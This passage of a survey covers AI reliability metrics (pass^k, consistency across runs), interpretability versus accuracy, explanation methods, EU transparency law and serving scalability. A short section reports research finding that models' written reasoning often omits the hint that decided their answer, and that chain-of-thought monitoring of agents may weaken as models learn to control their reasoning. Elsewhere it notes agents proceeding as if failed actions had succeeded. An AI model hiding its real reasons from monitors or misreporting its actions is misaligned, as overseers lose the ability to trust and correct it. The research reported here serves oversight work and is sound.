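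Estimating pass@k and pass^k reliably takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. With one more success, pass^8 would have been 20%, and with two more it would have been 100%. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its attempts were independent, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is correct on average over many evaluations, but an estimate of pass^8 from only ten trials is unreliable.

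### An exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether leading models are consistent on questions that most people find easy. They collected widely shared examples of elementary mistakes by language models and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each remaining question, changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, and again kept only variants that some model had failed. This produced 315 families of five prompts.

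Four people answered the original question in each family without a calculator or the internet. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. It dropped another 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. It then removed one variant from each of the 136 remaining families, which left four prompts per family and 544 in total. Pictures appear in 79 of these families.

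Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The researchers scored each family by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four prompts. This product estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, are all correct. The table shows the top five models and three others.

| Model | One try | All 4 runs on one prompt | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
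| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs had to be right. Small differences in accuracy also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

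A model can have a low family score even if its answers do not change from run to run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% when only one of four runs had to be right and 97.5% when all four did, so it got nearly all its missed prompts wrong every time. These were only about a dozen prompts, but they were spread over about ten families, and each one spoiled its family's score. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results.

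Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family, it usually made them on just one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 errors in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together caused 11. A change that looks harmless to a person can therefore make a question much harder for many models.

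### Errors in vision and the price of consistency

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or by miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed on 84% of the cases. Prompts with pictures made up 58% of the exam, which partly explains the high share of picture errors. But Kelly and colleagues also found that all the leading models did worse on prompt families with pictures than on text-only ones.

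Models can often become more consistent by reasoning for longer before they answer, but this uses more tokens. At its low setting, Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 29 reasoning tokens and got 63.1% of families entirely right. At its high setting, it used 6,616 tokens and got 80.5%. Nearly all the improvement was outside vision. Its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its low one, with no measurable gain. A buyer would have to test whether the extra reasoning is worth the price for a particular model and task.

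The family scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday questions, because the team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. The 18 models in the final test played no part in that filter, but answers from models in the final test did influence the audit and the choice of which variant to drop from each family. When the audit flagged no variant in a family, the team dropped the redundant one that models passed most often, which made the exam harder. Scores on a random sample of easy questions would probably be higher.

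People also made mistakes. On the original questions that stayed in the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, even though the team had already removed the questions that people found hardest. The best models did better than that on one try. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of four related prompts, they would get all four right only 68% of the time (0.908⁴). Nobody has measured how consistent people are on this exam, so there is no evidence from it that they are more reliable than the best models. But people and models find different things hard. Among the broad categories of candidate questions, people did best on vision, where models did worst, so a person checking a model's reading of a picture may well catch its mistakes.

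### Twelve measures for agents

An agent can also succeed repeatedly but still behave unacceptably, for example by spending 50 times as much on one run as on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measured several aspects of agents' behavior separately. They took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must also plan for how a system fails.

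| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar kinds of action, take them in a similar order, and consume similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, after changes in data formats, and after rephrasing |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether confidence is higher for successes than failures (discrimination), and a combined score |
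| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench that simulate customer service at an airline, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. Agents attempted each task five times, with random token choice switched off where the model allowed it. The team notes that the results may therefore overstate how consistent agents are at ordinary settings.

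If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent completes in eight of ten runs has a consistency score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds in half its runs and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a perfectly consistent agent can still perform badly.

In the following examples, an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to its consistency. Princeton's results page *Consistency on GAIA* lists an outcome consistency of 0.72 for an agent with 20.0% accuracy and 0.70 for one with 71.5%. With five runs per task, a score of 0.70 means that between 31% and 47% of the tasks had mixed results. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores of 0.77 for an agent with 83.1% accuracy, 0.58 for one with 72.3% and 0.69 for one with 32.1%.

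Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but serious failures. Progress was uneven:

- Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but to take them in a different order.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.
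- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- The newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

Calibration is of limited use without discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help its owner decide which results to check.

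The evidence from τ-bench is limited because, with only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The team also used only one agent program per benchmark, and a different one might have made the same models more or less consistent.

### Rephrased requests and faulty tools

To test robustness to rephrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. A question about the latest census figure for the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The score is accuracy on the new versions divided by accuracy on the original, capped at 1.

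When tasks were rephrased, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas slightly misreading a research question can start a different search. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* shows that an agent with 74.7% accuracy kept 94% of it after rephrasing, and one with 29.9% accuracy kept only 70%. However, an agent with 37.8% accuracy kept 93%, while one almost twice as accurate kept 89%. Some of the losses may come from the test itself, since a rewrite that dropped a detail would also have lowered the score. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but they describe filtering out only very short rewrites.

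Agents coped much better with technical faults, such as a tool timing out or returning a server error, and most scored close to the maximum. But the test was fairly mild, because faulty calls could recover. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, and a faulty call then had up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Under the published procedure, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) failed.

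Newer agents still have trouble when a tool doesn't do what they expect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt succeeded only if the agent left all the records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved problems such as an unresolved tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an action whose conditions the agent had not met. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. These problems include more than technical faults, but the result suggests that high scores on Rabanser and colleagues' fault test do not mean that agents have mastered their tools.

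### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, developers can find the cause or stop giving it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. An accurate agent may also get much worse after a small change in its input, which its ordinary accuracy score would not reveal. Rabanser and colleagues agree that separate reliability tests would be unnecessary at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can safely claim to be certain every time. But they call this point "practically vacuous" today. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

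Very high accuracy guarantees high consistency, but the guarantee weakens quickly as accuracy falls. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0 at 50%.

Among newer models, accuracy is a good guide to which is more reliable on easy questions, but on longer tasks with moderate success rates, buyers need results from repeated runs. On Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by accuracy on one try or by family score gives the same order except for two swapped pairs of neighbors, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the same model. Accuracy was a weaker guide on the business tasks, which Li and colleagues ran 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20. Kimi-K3, an open model, succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts but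 completed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second when all 20 had to succeed.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reach a similar view by drawing on the study of how machines fail. They call average task success on its own the least informative form of reliability evidence, and propose measures including how often all repeated attempts succeed. They also add two dimensions to the Princeton team's four: recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and undo a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and restrict what the system does).

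They also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Pass^k usually counts this as a failure. Kelly and colleagues scored every refusal as an error because they saw no good reason to refuse such harmless questions, and this lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points. In a bank or a hospital, a system that sometimes hands over a difficult case may be better than one that always answers.

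How much consistency a system needs depends partly on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work well with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, even if its errors are unpredictable, but the same error rate could rule out an agent that changes customers' bookings unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that high consistency would be a defect in brainstorming, because users want different ideas each time.

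## Must an explainable model be less accurate?

People often want to know why a model produced an output before they act on it. A model is explainable to the extent that they can get a true and usable account of the reasons. On data in tables, such as loan applications or patient records, models that people can read are often nearly as accurate as complex ones. For writing text and for most work with images, nobody has built a readable model of comparable accuracy, so users depend on explanations that may not match what the model did.

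### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a scoring table that predicts whether a person released from prison will be rearrested within three years. An algorithm used past records to choose the table's questions and the points for each.

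| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total gives the risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − total))

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. A 30-year-old with the same record gets 1 point and a risk of 50%. A judge can check the arithmetic and see that the table leaves out how serious the latest offense was.

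An explainable boosting machine makes finer distinctions. It learns a separate curve for each feature (an input variable, such as income), adds terms for a few pairs of features, and sums the results. Suppose a lender's model starts at −2.0 for every applicant. One applicant's debts add 0.9, a good income subtracts 0.4, and a short credit history combined with missed payments adds 0.5. The sum is −1.0, which converts to a default risk of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1), or 27%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact because they show the same contributions the model adds up.

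### Dividing a prediction among its features

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP gives each input feature a share of the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.30 when only A is known, 0.20 when only B is known and 0.60 when both are known. The program typically handles an unknown feature by averaging the output over that feature's values from other cases.

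| Order in which the features become known | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the full difference between 0.60 and 0.10. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

value of i = sum over all sets S without i of: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

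Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values can hide how features work together. If feature A alone raises the output by 0.20 and feature B alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50, the method splits the extra 0.20 equally between them. The final values do not show that this extra came from the combination. The number of feature sets in the calculation also doubles with each added feature. With 39 features there are 2³⁹ sets, about 550 billion, so programs have to approximate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

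### Judging an explanation

Researchers judge explanations by several properties, which need different tests.

| Property | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches what the model computes | Change a feature that the explanation ranks highly and see whether the output changes |
| Stability | Nearly identical cases get similar explanations | Compare the top five features before and after a tiny change |
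| Sparsity | A person has few parts to read | Count the rules, points or features |
| Usefulness | People make better decisions with the explanation | Show it to a random half of users and compare their decisions |

An explanation that named the same three features for every case would be sparse and perfectly stable, but it could be false every time. Faithfulness is especially hard to establish, which may be one reason practitioners in Lewis and colleagues' survey rated explainability among the hardest properties to test.

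Some post-hoc methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one. Rudin points out that if the imitation agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. It can also match the original's outputs while using different variables. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that used race could imitate the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

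### The time an explanation takes

A model that predicts quickly can be slow to explain. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) compared models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of network traffic. Three were a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Tolay explained their outputs with TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute Shapley values for tree-based models.

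| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when half the cases are attacks | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Time to classify 5,000 cases | 0.0004 seconds | 0.025 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Time to explain them | 5.6 seconds | 700.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Average overlap of top five features after a tiny change | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The forest and XGBoost were equally accurate, but the forest's explanations took 476 times as long to compute. Tolay timed the 5,000 explanations only once, on one computer, so the exact ratio is uncertain. However, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

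To measure stability, Tolay slightly changed the traffic statistics in 100 cases, keeping only changes that left the model's answer the same and its confidence almost the same. Tolay then compared the top five features before and after each change, dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. The median for XGBoost was 0.67, or four shared features out of six, so one of the five main reasons for an alarm typically changed when almost nothing else had. The forest's explanations were the most stable but also the slowest. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar check on the top three features in its tests for medical systems before deployment.

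People can also misread an accurate ranking. XGBoost's built-in importance measure was heavily concentrated on one feature, Number. When Tolay removed Number and retrained the model, performance hardly changed, presumably because other features carried much the same information. The ranking described one trained model and did not show that a detector needed Number.

A security team could save time by explaining only some cases. Explaining only the alarms roughly halved the work on the balanced data, but it covered none of the missed attacks, which the model had labeled harmless. Tolay therefore added cases labeled harmless whose estimated attack risk was above a low threshold. This covered about 95% of missed attacks and saved 15% to 23% of the work. On the original data, where about 95% of cases were attacks, it saved less than 3%.

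### What Shapley values leave open

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive Shapley value for income does not imply that more income raises the score, nor does a value of zero imply that income makes no difference, though many people would interpret the values that way.

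Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, when the average across applicants is 40%. The Shapley values must add up to the difference between the two, so income gets +0.20. It gets this value whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chance, because the method compares the applicant with other people, not with the same person earning slightly more.

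The theorem covers every method with two properties. The values must add up to the difference between the output and its average, and if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature must get the value it would have on its own. Suppose somebody uses only these values to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model responds to small changes in a feature. If the model belongs to a flexible class, such as neural networks, then in the worst case

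sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip does equally well. The theorem does not apply to very simple model classes, such as linear models, for which the values are reliable.

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that examine only small changes around a case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

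Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. For a model with ten features whose output cannot jump too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and give no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small model but requires a lot of compute for a large one.

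### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to use written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw an AI model's suggestions for some cases, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some suggestions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

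| What clinicians saw | Change from their usual accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Sound model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have helped clinicians notice that a biased model was relying on the wrong features, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. The clinicians spent only a short time with the system, and a scoring table might have worked better than a heatmap. Still, a hospital cannot assume that explanations will protect patients from a bad model.

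### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and calls it a myth that these must be less accurate. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake on a COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

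COMPAS, a long commercial questionnaire, did no better than three rules. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weaker evidence against complex machine learning than it may seem. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, then correcting them. A test on a fixed dataset cannot measure this gain.

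Her explanation for why accurate simple models should exist rests on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

ε is the loss of accuracy a user would accept. Rudin suspects that the set is often large, because data are finite. If it is also varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler one can closely approximate, and that simpler model may then belong to the set too.

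D'Amour and colleagues treated the same abundance of equally good models as a danger, because some of them fail when the data changes. Rudin argues that it lets developers choose a model they can read. Her argument makes an accurate simple model likely, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular task. Thousands of neural networks could score about the same on a task where no short list of rules comes close.

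Finding the simple model can also be hard. For rule lists, Rudin describes a search for the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. A scoring table with ten features and whole-number points from −10 to 10 has 21¹⁰ possible versions, about 17 trillion. Newer algorithms can rule out most of them without checking each one, and the program that produced the three rules took less than a minute. Developers also need people who know the subject well enough to say what counts as readable. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when a mistake could keep somebody in prison.

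She suggests a law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see what, if anything, they would gain from the opaque model.

### Accuracy on tables of data

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) makes this kind of comparison on 24 real datasets on topics such as credit, health and marketing. The last column gives the number of parts a reviewer would have to inspect to know the whole model.

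| Model | Type | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Opaque, boosted trees | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable, one curve per feature plus pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Opaque, boosted trees | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Interpretable, weighted rules | 0.900 | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's method, better version | Interpretable, short patterns | 0.900 | 140 |

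The explainable boosting machine lost almost no accuracy, but it had about as many parts as the opaque models. It is still easier to read because it has one curve per feature, while boosted trees spread a feature's effect over many branches. Reducing the parts to about 140 lowered AUC by roughly 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. The counts are only a rough guide to reading effort, since one RuleFit rule often combines three or four conditions.

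Krishnamoorthy also tested the interpretable method on the 155 hepatitis records that Breiman had used to argue for putting accuracy first. The better of its two versions slightly outperformed the boosted trees. The difference may be due to chance because there were so few patients, but the example no longer clearly favors opaque models.

The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models varies widely by task, which an average doesn't show. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a score that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best interpretable model matched the best opaque one on one dataset and scored 6.4 points lower on another. Logistic regression scored 0.701 against 0.716 for XGBoost on one dataset, but 0.358 against 0.974 on another. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability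 in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from 16 drug-research tasks, in which interpretable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only to a limited extent.

It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to choose. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas did best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

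Results from a larger competition are less favorable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A tuned explainable boosting machine was rated 1,236 and a tuned LightGBM model 1,450, so LightGBM should beat it on about 77% of datasets. Elo counts wins but not their margins, so a model can lose often by very little. TabArena also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. The best method's error was on average 15.0% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 9.0% lower than LightGBM's. By this measure, the interpretable model's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. If LightGBM got 10% of cases wrong, the explainable boosting machine would get about 10.7% wrong.

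Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models for tables. Large neural networks trained in advance on many tables can now make predictions for a new one without further training. In 2025, the best method on each TabArena dataset had 7.8% less error on average than CatBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a figure of 16.3%. Comparing more methods makes the best result look better by chance alone, but these networks also lead the overall ranking. By November, *TabAbax* (2026) listed another of them, Kumo-Tabular, ahead of TabPFN-3.5. Most of the evidence that interpretable models are nearly as accurate compares them with boosted trees, so it may understate how much accuracy a user now gives up by choosing an interpretable model.

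### Images and language

A scoring table needs meaningful features, such as age or income. A photograph consists of pixel values, and a single pixel reveals little about whether the picture contains a tumor. Rudin accepts that deep networks are far more accurate on images, and proposes building some interpretability into them. In one design, a network that identifies birds learns typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Networks of this design were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from.

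This design explains a prediction better than a heatmap does, because the similarities and weights are part of the network's actual calculation. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. But the design's explanation is still partial, because a deep network computes the similarity between two bird heads and a person cannot see why it scored them as similar. The design suits tasks in which experts also point to parts of a picture.

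For general language work, there is no interpretable model to compare against. A short list of rules may be enough to sort complaints by topic, but it cannot summarize a contract or write a program. A hospital or law firm that wants those abilities has to use a model that nobody can fully interpret, which makes London's demand for proof of accuracy in each intended use more important.

### A language model's written reasoning

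The steps that a reasoning model writes can look like an explanation of its answer. Unlike SHAP values, they come before the answer and can affect it. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers step by step may depend on the partial results it has written. However, it may also use information that does not appear in the steps.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The test shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out the deciding factor, though it covers only one kind of omission and both models are now old.

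A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that changes in how developers build models could make monitoring less effective. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two such changes. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any steps, and some kinds of later training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds that visible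 reasoning and other signs people use to oversee AI agents are becoming less informative.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Each system's instructions must describe its limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The EU does not require the models themselves to be interpretable. Article 13 is in the same group of requirements as Article 15, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

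When an organization relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit-scoring program, for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 86 lets that person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

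EU data-protection law already requires companies to explain automated credit decisions. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

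The court suggested it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A lender can find this out for any model, including an opaque one, by changing an entry in the data and running the model again. Shapley values would be an unreliable guide to this. Rudin doubts that such answers are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest useful change differs between people. Paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant, but another may find it easier to change something else.

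## Is scalability a property of the model or of the system that serves it?

Scalability is the ability to handle a growing load within the required response time and cost. It depends largely on the serving system, which is the hardware and software that receive requests, run the model and return results. A company can often serve more users without changing its model by adding machines or dividing the work between them more efficiently. But the model's design determines how much computation and memory each request takes, which limits how far the serving system can scale.

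CRISP-ML(Q) treats scalability as something to check in each candidate model. Lewis and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute put it on their first list of properties because the general standard ISO/IEC 25010 and both of the earlier studies they used included it, but they unanimously removed it in the first round of sorting. They argue that a scalability test mainly tests the serving infrastructure and the system's overall architecture, and involves only two properties of the model, time behavior and deployability. Time behavior is whether the model produces outputs within the required response time and throughput. Deployability is whether a team can put the model into production within set limits on time and resources. Practitioners still seem to want scalability on the list, since it was among the ten properties they mentioned most often in the survey and came up again when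 the researchers asked what the list lacked.

### Why waiting times rise before a server is full

Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects latency (the time one request takes) with throughput (the number of requests or tokens a system handles per second):

requests in progress = arrivals per second × average seconds per request

If 50 requests arrive each second and take an average of 4 seconds each, about 200 are in progress at any moment, and the system needs enough memory for all of them. If a fault raises the average to 6 seconds, the number rises to about 300 even though requests still arrive at the same rate.

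Latency itself depends on how close the system is to its capacity. Suppose one server can handle 10 requests a second on average, but requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue,

average time per request = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals per second)

| Arrivals per second | Average time, including waiting | Time within which 99% finish | Requests in progress |
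|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 4 |
| 9 | 1 second | 4.6 seconds | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds | 9.2 seconds | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 46 seconds | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a second increases the load by 19% but quadruples the average time a request takes. Real traffic doesn't follow the formula exactly, but latency commonly rises steeply near full capacity. *MLPerf Endpoints*, a page from MLCommons, the industry group that runs the MLPerf speed tests, warns that latency always rises sharply as utilization peaks and that averages don't show this.

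At 9.5 arrivals a second, doubling the model's speed would cut the average time from 2 seconds to about 0.1. Adding a second server that runs the original model and takes requests from the same queue would cut it to about 0.13 seconds. The first remedy concerns time behavior and the second concerns deployability, and a company can choose whichever is cheaper.

Adding machines causes a problem of its own when one request needs answers from many of them, as a web search often does. Suppose each of 100 machines is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is

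1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

so most users wait for a slow machine, although each machine is fast 99% of the time. Engineers call these long waits tail latency. Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google described a remedy in 2013: if a machine has not answered within a short time, send the same request to another one and use whichever answer comes first. They tested this on a Google database, reading 1,000 values spread over 100 servers and sending a second request after 10 milliseconds. The time within which 99.9% of the reads finished fell from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, with only 2% more requests.

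### How a server writes many answers at once

A language model first processes the prompt many tokens at a time, which keeps the processor busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic, so a processor that serves one user is idle much of the time.

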